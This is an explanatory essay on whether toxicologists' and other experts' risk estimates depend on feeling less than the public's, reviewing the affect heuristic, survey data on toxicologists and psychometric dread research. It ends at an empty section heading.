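# Are experts' estimates of catastrophe less affect-laden than the public's?

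## What does it mean for a probability estimate to be affect-laden?

In the psychology of risk, affect means a feeling that something is good or bad. A probability estimate is affect-laden if the person making it would give a different number, on the same evidence, if they felt differently about the hazard. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have asked the public to judge nuclear power, pesticides, vaccines and dozens of other hazards, and many of their findings suggest that feelings influence the answers.

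These findings fit the common assumption that a toxicologist's or machine learning researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe reflects evidence, while a layperson's reflects fear. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how experts think, and a person can know a great deal about a hazard and still have strong feelings about it, perhaps because of what they know.

Affect includes much more than alarm. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person may sense without being aware of it. One of their experiments shows that affect can influence a judgment without strong emotion. They asked people to rate the attractiveness of a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, on a scale from 0 to 20, and the average was 9.4. When they added a loss of 5 cents for the other 29 outcomes, the average rose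 to 14.9, even though the gamble was now strictly worse. They attribute the increase to people having no clear feeling about $9 on its own but feeling that $9 against 5 cents is a very good deal.

Dread is the strong negative feeling that people attach to hazards they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Risk researchers measure it with rating scales. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. People sometimes state a figure that differs from their credence because they round or want to make an impression. That is a separate problem from affect, which can alter the credence itself.

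How high an estimate is, how much feeling shaped it and how accurate it is are separate questions, but complaints about "alarmist" estimates usually confuse them. An actuary who reads a ninety-year-old's chance of dying within five years off a table gives a high estimate that doesn't depend on feeling. Someone may put the chance of brake failure in an old car very low because they are fond of the car. That estimate is affect-laden, but it may still be right, since the car may have excellent brakes. Here, a cooler estimate means one that depends less on affect, whether it is high or low.

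### How the affect heuristic works

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people often judge how risky or beneficial something is by consulting their feelings about it. They named this shortcut the affect heuristic. In rough outline, their account is that experience attaches good and bad feelings to a person's mental images, which include words, smells and ideas as well as pictures. When someone asks the person about nuclear power, some of these images come to mind, along with the feelings attached to them. The person forms an overall impression from the mixture, without listing pros and cons or searching memory for accidents, and bases the answer on that impression. A bad impression becomes "high risk" if the question was about risk, and "low benefit" if it was about benefit.

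The shortcut saves effort, and it may be sensible, because a feeling built up over years can condense a lot of experience. Slovic and colleagues support this point with the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the frontal part of the brain. These patients had intact memory and logic, but they could no longer attach feelings to the expected consequences of their actions, and they made terrible decisions.

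If a single feeling shapes how people judge both risk and benefit, they should judge things they see as more beneficial to be less risky. Among activities that are still allowed, actual risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because risky activities with little benefit tend to get banned. But people's ratings usually show the opposite pattern, which researchers call the inverse risk–benefit relation. People rate vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and safe, and cigarettes and food additives as dangerous and not much use. Alhakami and Slovic had shown in 1994 that this relation is linked to how much a person likes the thing being rated. But it could also have arisen without any feeling, if people asked to rate risk subtracted the benefits first and reported a kind of net riskiness.

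### Two experiments and a replication

Finucane and colleagues designed two experiments to separate these explanations. In one, they gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only texts that presented the technologies in one of four ways: high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors but did not mention the benefits of nuclear power. Students rated risk and benefit on 10-point scales before and after reading.

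Students who read only about a technology's risk also changed their ratings of its benefit, which someone who weighs the two separately would have no reason to do. After students read the low-risk text about nuclear power, their mean rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their mean rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the shift in the attribute students had read about correlated at −0.75 with the shift in the other attribute.

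That correlation describes group averages. The tendency is real, but many individuals did not show it on a given trial. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

The other experiment used time pressure, on the reasoning that people in a hurry deliberate less and rely more on their impressions. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on 7-point scales. About half could take as long as they liked. The rest had a countdown clock that gave them 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. Leaving out cigarettes and solar power, which were extreme on both scales,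 the average correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference only just approached significance on a one-tailed test, so this is weak evidence that time pressure strengthened the negative correlation.

The item-by-item results are more persuasive. For each hazard, Finucane and colleagues tested whether people who rated it as more beneficial also rated it as less risky. The mean correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

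Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment on information, though not the one on time pressure, with 1,552 participants, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The correlation, −0.75 in the original, was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. However, people who read that a technology brings little benefit lowered their ratings of its benefit but did not raise their ratings of its risk. In the original data, the only two of the twelve combinations that went against the prediction also involved low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may arouse little feeling. Or people may know that useless things are seldom dangerous, because nobody would tolerate them if they were.

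They also point out that neither they nor the original experimenters showed that affect connects the two ratings, which users of this research often overlook. Participants may read "risky" as a word for bad and "beneficial" as a word for good, in which case the inverse relation partly reflects how they interpret the words. It is well established that changing people's view of a technology's risk changes their view of its benefit. Affect is a plausible explanation for this, but it needs support from other evidence.

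### Mood and fear

Some of that support comes from experiments on mood, which have the further advantage that participants estimated quantities, whereas the students above only marked a scale from "not at all risky" to "very risky". Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a newspaper-style account of one person's death, supposedly for a study of news reporting. The same people later estimated how many deaths various causes produce, in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how common any cause of death is. Even so, readers' estimates for all causes were about 40% higher than a control group's.

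A story about leukaemia raised estimates for stomach cancer no more than estimates for tornadoes, even though both diseases are cancers. In a further experiment, Tversky and Johnson used a story about a run of misfortunes with no death or danger in it, and it raised estimates almost as much as the other stories did. The rise extended to estimates of divorce and bankruptcy. They published this work more fully in 1983, and it is the classic demonstration that a bad mood alone can raise estimates of risk.

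The affect heuristic relies on a person's feeling about a particular hazard, which is different from their mood. A feeling about nuclear power changes their estimate of its risk. A low mood isn't about anything in particular, so it raises all their risk estimates together and should leave the order much the same. If a specialist rates one hazard far above the others, a long-standing dislike of that hazard would explain this better than a week of low mood.

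Fear also needs separate treatment because it can conflict with a person's probability estimate. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) discusses immediate, visceral reactions to danger, such as fear, anxiety and dread. In the affect heuristic, feeling is an input to judgment, and the two normally agree, but *Risk as Feelings* focuses more on cases where they conflict. For example, many people who are terrified of flying know that crashes are very rare. Their fear determines whether they board the plane, even though they would still give a low probability of a crash.

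Fear also depends on how vividly a person can picture an outcome, and only weakly on how likely the outcome is. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a loss of $20. People would pay $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at a 1% chance and only $10 at 99%.

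Visible fear is therefore weak evidence that affect influenced a person's estimate. Forecasters can be frightened without the fear changing their number, and a calm forecaster may rely on a mild positive feeling that nobody notices, including the forecaster.

### A simple model

A small formula helps to keep these things apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

logit(stated p) = logit(evidence-based p) + b × a

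The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The evidence-based p is the probability the judge would give from the evidence alone. The variable a is how negatively the judge feels about the hazard, from −2 (very favourable) to +2 (very unfavourable), and b is how heavily the judge relies on that feeling. Working in logits keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and means that a given feeling multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever their starting value.

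Suppose the evidence supports 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and b is 0.8. For a judge with a = +2, the added term is 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about 5, so the judge states about 9%. For a judge with a = −2, the term is −1.6, which divides the odds by about 5, so the judge states about 0.4%. The table adds three other judges for comparison.

| Evidence-based p | Feeling (a) | Reliance (b) | Stated p |
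|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2 | 0.8 | about 9% |
| 2% | −2 | 0.8 | about 0.4% |
| 2% | +2 | 0.2 | about 3% |
| 2% | +2 | 0 | 2% |
| 20% | −2 | 0 | 20% |

On these assumptions, the 9% and 0.4% estimates are equally affect-laden, because aversion has raised one exactly as far, in logits, as enthusiasm has lowered the other. Most people would mistakenly call the judge who gives 0.4% the level-headed one. The judges in the third and fourth rows feel just as negative about the hazard as the judge who gives 9%, but they rely on that feeling little or not at all. The last judge gives the highest estimate in the table, and affect has no influence on it.

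None of this determines which judges are accurate. Suppose all five judges have missed some important evidence, and a better-informed person would say 10%. The judge who says 9% is then the closest of the five, by luck.

The model makes at least two important simplifications. It treats feeling and evidence as separate inputs, although people acquire many of their feelings by learning about the hazard. It also represents all feeling as one number from bad to good, although two bad feelings can have opposite effects. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which anxiety made people prefer options with low risk and low reward, while sadness did the reverse.

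### Four tests for affect

A judge may estimate 9% because feeling pushed them above the 2% that the evidence supports, or because they ignored feeling and read the evidence as supporting 9%. Researchers therefore can't infer anything about b from one person's single estimate and have to compare answers, which they do in four main ways.

The oldest test is to look for the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which is easy to find. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedish adults about 64 activities, from skydiving to playing chess. Across the activities, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both, and at −0.86 when one group rated risk and a different group rated benefit. This counts against the idea that people create the relation by offsetting one rating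 against the other, since those who rated only risk had no benefit rating in front of them. But it doesn't show that feeling is responsible. Taking ecstasy probably is riskier and less beneficial than reading a book, and two groups of well-informed people would produce a negative correlation over a list with many such items. The typical correlation within one person's ratings was also weaker, at −0.50. And a correlation of any size doesn't show whether the ratings as a whole are too high or too low.

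A sharper test is to describe hazards so that someone judging only by the evidence should rate them all about equally risky. If people's estimates still follow their feelings, differences in the evidence are a poor explanation. Psychologists have tried this on toxicologists, with chemicals at very low exposures. But an expert may have private reasons for thinking that one chemical is worse than the official threshold implies, and may dislike it for those same reasons. The estimates would then correlate with the feelings even though the feelings had not influenced them.

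Researchers can also change the elicitation format, the form in which they ask for the number, such as a percentage, a frequency or odds. The evidence is the same in every format, so an answer that shifts must depend on something else. The shift shows that the estimate is unstable, but affect is only one of several possible causes, and another is difficulty with arithmetic. Gambling research by Slovic and colleagues illustrates the problem, although it concerns the value of bets and not probabilities. People rated a 29 in 36 chance of $2 as much more attractive than a 7 in 36 chance of $9 (13.2 against 7.5), but put a lower price on it ($1.25 against $2.11). The researchers first explained this without mentioning feeling. They argued that because prices and payoffs are both in dollars, payoffs weigh more when people set a price. They later came to see affect in the pattern as well.

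The most direct test is to change people's feelings and see whether their estimates change. Only this test can show that affect causes the difference, and only if the researcher changes nothing else, which is hard to do. Tversky and Johnson's sad stories come close, because a story about leukaemia contains no information about tornadoes, but they changed readers' general mood rather than their feelings about a particular hazard. Finucane and colleagues did target feelings about the technology itself, but their texts did so by giving readers information, which might have reasonably changed their estimates regardless of how they felt.

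Researchers can also use pictures to try to change how people feel about a hazard. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, showed 143 Americans images of hazards such as a car crash or a cancerous stomach lining, and separately asked them to recall either two or eight people they knew of who had died from that cause. Asking for more deaths raised estimates of mortality more than the images did. However, the images shifted people's reported feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale, so they could hardly have changed the estimates much, and the comparison may not show that memory matters more than feeling. Efendić also found signs that recalling deaths raises estimates partly by making people feel worse.

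This last test is also difficult to apply to specialists. Finucane and colleagues worked with undergraduates and Efendić with paid online volunteers, and both tried to change feelings for a few minutes. A specialist's feelings about a hazard may have taken twenty years to form. If a photograph doesn't change those feelings, the specialist's estimate won't change either, even if it depends heavily on them.

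## Do toxicologists judge chemicals by how they feel about them?

A basic principle of toxicology is that the dose makes the poison. Any substance can do harm in a large enough amount, and many do none in a small enough one. Feelings are much less sensitive to amounts, so someone who hates the thought of dioxin will probably hate the thought of a billionth of a gram of it. Chemicals are therefore a good test of whether experts judge by evidence or by feeling. The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of the originators of the affect heuristic, surveyed toxicologists several times from 1988 on.

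In most of this research, people rated hazards and agreed or disagreed with statements about chemicals. These surveys give a good idea of where experts differ from laypeople and from each other, but they didn't measure feelings. Two other studies, both of British toxicologists, asked about feelings and are the main evidence that toxicologists use the affect heuristic.

### Dose and exposure

For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The questionnaire took almost a year to develop because the questions had to be simple enough for laypeople without seeming crude to toxicologists.

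The public paid much less attention to dose than the toxicologists did. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic give some of the public's answers in a shorter article, also called *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil is Kraus under a later name). Fewer than half of the people in Portland, and fewer than a quarter in a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Forty per cent of the public respondents said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals, and 30% would not agree that a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about.

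Neil and colleagues compare this way of thinking to contagion, in which even brief contact with something bad passes on the harm. They borrow the idea from research on disgust, so the public's insensitivity to dose may come from a feeling, or it may just be a mistaken belief about how carcinogens work. People did recognise that dose matters for prescription drugs. The researchers had predicted this because people take medicines and know about overdoses. But most people presumably also like medicines more than pesticides, so the affect heuristic would predict it too.

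The Canadian survey had a much better sample of the public. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993 and compared the 150 replies with telephone interviews of 1,506 Canadian adults from 1992. For 36 of 38 hazards, members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to answer "high risk", often by a wide margin. More than four in five toxicologists rejected the statement that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day, and 94% rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with nothing in between.

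British toxicologists were, if anything, less worried. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a survey to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society in January 1994, and 312 replied. Of those, 90.7% disagreed that exposure to a carcinogen means probable cancer, and 93.2% agreed that chemicals have improved our health more than they have harmed it. There was no matching survey of the British public.

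A larger American survey found similar attitudes about twenty years after the first. For STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), researchers at George Mason University analysed complete answers from 937 members of the Society of Toxicology. Fewer than one in five agreed that any exposure to a harmful chemical is unacceptable, but a slight majority saw pesticides as a significant health risk. At people's current levels of exposure, 89% rated smoking a high risk, compared with 9% for bisphenol A, which manufacturers use to harden plastics, and 3% for Teflon. Like the earlier surveys, this one did not measure affect.

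In the British survey, 79.8% of toxicologists called smoking a high risk and 50.3% said the same of asbestos, but none gave that rating to tap water, food additives or mercury fillings. If they were just relaxed about hazards in general, their ratings would have varied less. Toxicologists have an advantage over the public on dose, at least, and estimates based on a better reading of the evidence tend to be more accurate. Those estimates could still be affect-laden, because feelings can push a well-informed estimate up or down as easily as a poorly informed one.

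### Trust in animal tests

Toxicologists can rarely test a suspected carcinogen on people, so they give large doses to rats and mice and extrapolate. Neil and colleagues expected toxicologists to trust this method more than the public did, but the two groups in the American survey hardly differed, and opinion in both was mixed. The later surveys asked about the method first in general and then on the assumption that a study had found cancer. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

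| Respondents | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public | 60.3% | 82.3% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 66.0% | 51.3% |
| British toxicologists | 48.1% | 34.9% |

The public trusted animal tests more when the tests had found cancer, and the toxicologists trusted them less. The toxicologists' lower trust has a good technical explanation, so it needn't be a sign of complacency. If a huge dose does a rat no harm, a small dose is probably safe for the rat too, but if a huge dose causes cancer, a small one may or may not. Most of the British toxicologists seem to have had something like this in mind, since 85.5% agreed that animal tests overestimate the risk to humans because some cancers appear only at high doses.

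The toxicologists were less consistent about their profession's abilities. Only 29.8% agreed that animal studies allow scientists to determine accurately how much of a chemical would harm a human, yet 67.0% thought experts can make reasonably accurate quantitative estimates of the health risks from chemicals in the environment. Slovic and colleagues admit they don't understand why. Trust in epidemiology might explain some of the difference, but about 60% of the same toxicologists thought epidemiological studies tend to overestimate cancer risks from chemicals. In Canada, where more toxicologists trusted animal tests, only 43.4% agreed with a similar statement about experts' accuracy.

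### Employer, gender and worldview

In all three countries, toxicologists who worked in industry were the least likely to accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. If toxicologists judged only by the evidence, and had all seen the same evidence, it should make little difference who employs them.

| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
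| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The American gap is large. The Canadian and British gaps are small enough that either could be chance, since each group had between a few dozen and about 120 people, but it would be quite a coincidence for all three to point the same way by chance. In Britain, industry toxicologists were more likely than academics to agree that animals predict human reactions in general (51.7% against 36.9%). They were more sceptical than academics only when an animal test had found cancer.

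Neil and colleagues call this an affiliation bias. It looks like one, since people who work for chemical companies have an interest in doubting bad news about chemicals. But an interest isn't a feeling, and the surveys can't separate either from experience. Industry toxicologists do more product testing, and may have seen more chemicals cause tumours in rats at enormous doses without any sign of harm to people. A third possible explanation, and the only one that starts from affect, is that people who already like chemicals are more willing to work for companies that make them.

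Differences in risk ratings between men and women also persisted among trained toxicologists. In the British survey, women were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high risks. The gap was widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Canadian toxicologists showed the same pattern, with the widest gaps for asbestos and breast implants, although only 33 women took part. Men in the British survey were more likely to believe that carcinogens have a threshold dose below which they do not cause tumours. Some of the difference may come from where men and women worked, as women made up 38.1% of the academics who replied and 22.9% of those in industry.

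Results like these don't show that women's risk judgments are more emotional than men's, though people sometimes read them that way. If feeling accounts for the gap, men's liking for nuclear power could be lowering their ratings, or women's dislike of it could be raising theirs, and the surveys provide no correct answer to compare either group with.

Worldviews are general attitudes to society, such as trust in authority or enthusiasm for technology. To see whether they mattered, Slovic and colleagues averaged each toxicologist's ratings of all the hazards into a single index. In Britain, this index correlated at 0.27 with agreeing that people in authority tend to abuse their power, and at −0.12 with agreeing that a high-technology society is important for health and well-being. In Canada, the correlations were 0.25 and −0.14. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.27 means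 that one variable accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Distrust of authority may also be a good reason to expect more risk, because a regulator who abuses power might let dangerous products through.

Two other findings from Canada are harder to explain by evidence alone. For 96% of the 703 possible pairs of hazards, toxicologists who rated one hazard as riskier than their colleagues did tended to rate the other as riskier too. Ratings of nuclear power correlated at 0.32 with ratings of street drugs, and it's difficult to think of a fact that bears on both. A general unease about hazards would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how people use words, if some toxicologists apply "moderate risk" to everything that others would call "slight".

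To see which attitudes accompanied high ratings, Slovic and colleagues also correlated the index with 26 statements about chemicals and society, separately for toxicologists and the public. The two sets of correlations were very similar (r = 0.84). Toxicologists gave lower ratings than the public, but much the same attitudes distinguished the more worried from the less worried in both groups. This is probably the best evidence in the surveys that expertise lowers people's ratings without changing much else about how they arrive at them. But some of the similarity was inevitable, because toxicologists and laypeople alike have a reason to rate the risks higher if they think regulators do a bad job of controlling chemicals.

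### Reading the same data

General attitudes can easily influence ratings of broad hazards such as "nuclear waste", so Slovic and colleagues also gave the toxicologists a technical task. They provided a table of results from a two-year study in which the US National Toxicology Program had exposed rats and mice to bromoethane, a chemical used to make other chemicals. The table identified it only as "Chemical B". The toxicologists had to judge how strong the evidence of cancer was in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice.

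The 312 British toxicologists disagreed a lot, and only eight of them matched the programme's expert panel on all four groups of animals. Agreement was highest for female mice, at 70.5%. The evidence there was strong, since 27 of 48 animals at the highest dose had tumours of the uterus and none of the 50 unexposed ones did. Only 27.9% agreed with the panel on male mice.

In Canada, toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer in this table were also more likely to be women and to see a high risk in nuclear power. That suggests general attitudes influenced a technical judgment. But they were also more likely to disagree that people in authority abuse their power, whereas toxicologists with high risk ratings tended to agree. Slovic and colleagues found these predictors by stepwise regression, which searches many variables for the ones that fit best and easily turns up chance patterns in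 a sample of 150.

The British sample was twice as large, and its results are less striking. Toxicologists who saw strong evidence in the table tended to trust this type of animal study (a correlation of 0.28, ignoring the sign), to have spent more years on experiments (0.19) and to work often with animals (0.16). Slovic and colleagues list only one hazard rating, for ozone depletion, as related to how toxicologists read the table (0.13). British toxicologists' readings of the data were therefore more closely related to their professional background than to how worried they were about risk in general.

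### Would a toxicologist drink the water?

Toxicologists know that a chemical's harm depends on its dose, but one of their answers in the British survey sounds a lot like fear. Asked about tap water containing a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern, 27.5% agreed that they would not drink it, 63.4% disagreed and the rest had no opinion. In Canada, 19.3% said they would refuse water with even a tiny amount of a carcinogen in it.

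Some of them may have refused because of what they know about carcinogens. Genotoxic carcinogens cause cancer by damaging DNA, and 59% of the British toxicologists disagreed that these chemicals have a threshold dose below which they cause no tumours. If there is no threshold, every glass adds a little risk, and it isn't unreasonable to avoid even a very small risk when bottled water is cheap. Others may not have trusted the regulators' idea of a safe level. About 31% disagreed that Britain regulates chemical risks sufficiently.

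More importantly, refusing to drink the water is a decision, not an estimate. A toxicologist might find the water revolting and refuse to drink it, yet still put the chance of harm at practically zero, just as the frightened flyer knows that crashes are rare. The answers are somewhat related to perceived risk, since those who would refuse tended to give hazards in general higher risk ratings (a correlation of 0.27). But the share of toxicologists whose estimates are affect-laden could be far above or below 27.5%.

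The answers to a question about babies' bottles are also hard to interpret. After reading a summary of studies on a rubber preservative, 78.5% of the British toxicologists judged its toxicity to be low or moderate, but 67.3% thought it was unacceptable in the rubber teats of babies' bottles. They may have reacted to the thought of a baby sucking on rubber that contained it. They may also have reasoned that babies are more vulnerable than adults, and the summary described the chemical as a moderate cause of skin allergies.

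In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, 91.0% of the toxicologists agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgments. Many of them probably believed that their own judgments were free of emotion, but they could not easily tell, since affect can be too faint to notice.

### Two studies of toxicologists' feelings

Slovic, Donald MacGregor, Torbjörn Malmfors and Iain Purchase then studied feelings directly. They described the results in *Influence of affective processes on toxicologists' judgments of risk*, a 1999 report for Decision Research, Slovic's institute in Oregon. They probably never published it in a journal. The selected publications in Slovic's curriculum vitae (2025) include several other reports from the institute but no such article from 1999 or the following decade, though a selective list could have left one out. In practice, readers know the results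 from the researchers' own reviews, especially *The affect heuristic*, which covers both studies in a single paragraph.

In the first study, members of the British Toxicology Society judged the risks and benefits of various hazards. Slovic and his co-authors report that the toxicologists, like laypeople, tended to judge an item as less beneficial the riskier they judged it to be, and that affect mediated this relation. Mediation normally means that much of the link between two variables disappears after allowing for a third, in this case how good or bad the toxicologists felt about each item.

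This finding is weaker than it may seem. A toxicologist who learns that a solvent causes leukaemia will probably see it as riskier and less useful, and also like it less. Feeling would then account statistically for the link between judgments of risk and benefit even if it influenced neither. Toxicologists, like laypeople, may also have read "risky" and "beneficial" as little more than synonyms for "bad" and "good".

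In the second study, the same toxicologists gave a quick intuitive rating of 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin, second-hand cigarette smoke and dioxin in food, on a scale from bad to good. They then judged the degree of risk from a very small exposure to each item, meaning less than 1/100 of the exposure that would begin to concern a regulatory agency.

Dioxin is far more potent than aspirin, so a toxicologist should rate the risks from a milligram of each very differently. But the test sets exposure at 1/100 of the level that would concern a regulator, and that level is much lower for dioxin because it takes potency into account. At that exposure, the risk from every chemical on the list should be tiny. Someone who judged only by the evidence should therefore give low and roughly equal ratings, whatever they felt about the chemicals.

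The toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they felt worse about. The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's 30 ratings of feeling and 30 ratings of risk. It was negative for 95 of the 97 respondents, with a median of −0.50. If feeling and judged risk had been unrelated, only about half of the correlations would have been negative.

### One respondent's correlation

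The table shows a correlation of −0.50 in an invented example with five chemicals. A toxicologist rates their feeling about each chemical from −2 (bad) to +2 (good) and its risk from 0 to 10. The average feeling is 0 and the average risk is 3. The last column gives the product of each chemical's differences from these two averages.

| Chemical | Feeling | Judged risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
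| Dioxin in food | −2 | 5 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| Benzene | −1 | 3 | −1 × 0 = 0 |
| Caffeine | 0 | 1 | 0 × −2 = 0 |
| Paracetamol | +1 | 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Aspirin | +2 | 2 | 2 × −1 = −2 |

The products add up to −5. The squared distances from the average add up to 10 for feeling and also to 10 for risk, so

r = −5 / √(10 × 10) = −0.50

This toxicologist's risk ratings don't depend on feeling alone. The toxicologist rates paracetamol second-highest for risk despite liking it fairly well, and caffeine lowest despite being indifferent to it. The squared correlation is 0.25, so feeling accounts for a quarter of the variation in this person's risk ratings.

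A second toxicologist with the same feelings might give risk ratings of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. On a scale that goes up to 10, all five are close to zero, as the evidence seems to warrant. The correlation is still −0.50, because dividing every rating by ten doesn't change it. A median of −0.50 could therefore come from toxicologists who saw serious danger in a trace of dioxin, or from toxicologists who thought every item was practically harmless and merely ranked them. Slovic and his co-authors write that the judged risk was high for the most disliked chemicals, but they don't give the average ratings, so it's hard to tell how high.

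### Could knowledge explain the correlation?

One objection is that toxicologists dislike some chemicals for good reasons. Their feelings may summarise what they know about a chemical's potency, how long it stays in the body and what kind of harm it does. The 1/100 rule roughly accounts for potency, but it doesn't account for everything, partly because of the toxicologists' beliefs about thresholds.

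Suppose a regulator starts to worry about a genotoxic carcinogen when exposure gives people a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. If risk is proportional to dose, 1/100 of that exposure still gives a risk of 1 in 100 million. A toxicologist may believe that aspirin does nothing at 1/100 of a worrying dose, and would then be right to rate the carcinogen as riskier. Since toxicologists presumably dislike carcinogens and like aspirin, their ratings could show a negative correlation between liking and risk even if they didn't consult their feelings. But a risk of 1 in 100 million is too small to justify a big difference between the ratings, so it matters a lot that the averages, which would show the size of the difference, are missing.

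A toxicologist might also disagree with the regulators about which levels are worrying. The near-unanimity of the result doesn't help rule this out, because toxicologists could agree either because they share feelings about chemicals or because they learned from the same textbooks.

Respondents rated each chemical's "degree of risk", and some may have taken that to include how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it was. They might then have rated a chemical that could cause cancer above one that could cause an upset stomach, even if both harms were equally unlikely. They had also just rated the same chemicals from bad to good, which could have encouraged matching answers.

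One result is harder to attribute to shared knowledge. The toxicologists who showed the strongest inverse relation between risk and benefit in the first study also tended to show the closest match between feeling and risk in the second. Slovic and his co-authors conclude that some toxicologists reliably depend on affect more than others do. That's plausible, but careful respondents would also show stronger correlations in both studies than careless ones, because careless answers add noise, which weakens any correlation.

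Feeling probably did influence many of these toxicologists, because the 1/100 rule removes the most obvious reason for rating the chemicals differently. The size of that influence is unknown, and it can't be compared with the public's because the researchers report no results from laypeople on the same task. The surveys suggest that laypeople would give higher ratings, as they pay less attention to dose. Their ratings wouldn't necessarily track their feelings more closely, since many people have no particular feeling about benzene, while a toxicologist may have developed one over many years.

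A better experiment would give toxicologists and laypeople the same list, ask for the chance of harm as a number, and vary feelings while holding the evidence fixed. Slovic and colleagues already did part of this when they called bromoethane "Chemical B", so toxicologists saw real data without a name to react to. A second group could see the same table under the name of a notorious pesticide, and a third under the name of a common medicine. This would come much closer to isolating the effect of feeling, although toxicologists would also draw on what they already knew about the named substance.

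## Does dread drive the public's risk judgments but not the experts'?

In the late 1970s, 95 laypeople and 15 risk professionals rated the same 30 hazards. The two groups' ratings did differ, but it's much less clear that feeling explains the difference. This one comparison provides much of the support for the common view in risk research that laypeople judge hazards by how much they dread them, while experts judge them by how many people they kill. *High impact low probability events* (2026), a review of research on rare disasters, still says that experts focus on technical estimates of fatalities and that laypeople's assessments closely follow dread and unfamiliarity.

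### How psychometric studies work

This research began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued in 1969 that society had already learned by trial and error which risks are acceptable, so researchers could infer them from accident statistics. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Slovic and two colleagues in Oregon, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, doubted several of Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly.

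Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe the method in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. People rate the overall riskiness of many hazards, and they also rate each hazard on scales for characteristics such as how voluntary it is, how well science understands it and how much dread it arouses. Researchers usually average the ratings across people, so that each hazard has one score on each scale, and then check which scales rise and fall together. For example, hazards that people see as voluntary also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions.

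Two dimensions, which the researchers called "dread risk" and "unknown risk", appear in most of these studies. Nuclear reactors scored high on both, and bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens scored high only on unknown risk, and nerve gas only on dread. Dread was the better predictor of laypeople's judgments. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they rated it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Almost forty years after the first survey, Americans still ranked the hazards in practically the same order, and dread had even more influence on their ratings.

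The dread factor's name is a little misleading, because the factor includes a lot besides feeling. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report for the European Food Safety Authority, lists its components, which include fear of the hazard but also whether the hazard is fatal, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. Someone can believe that a burst dam would kill thousands without feeling much about it. The single scale for dread is closer to a measure of affect than the whole factor is.

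Respondents also have to use the characteristics the researchers picked. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial facilities, nobody brought up future generations, although people show concern for them when a questionnaire includes a scale on the subject.

### Fifteen experts and 95 laypeople

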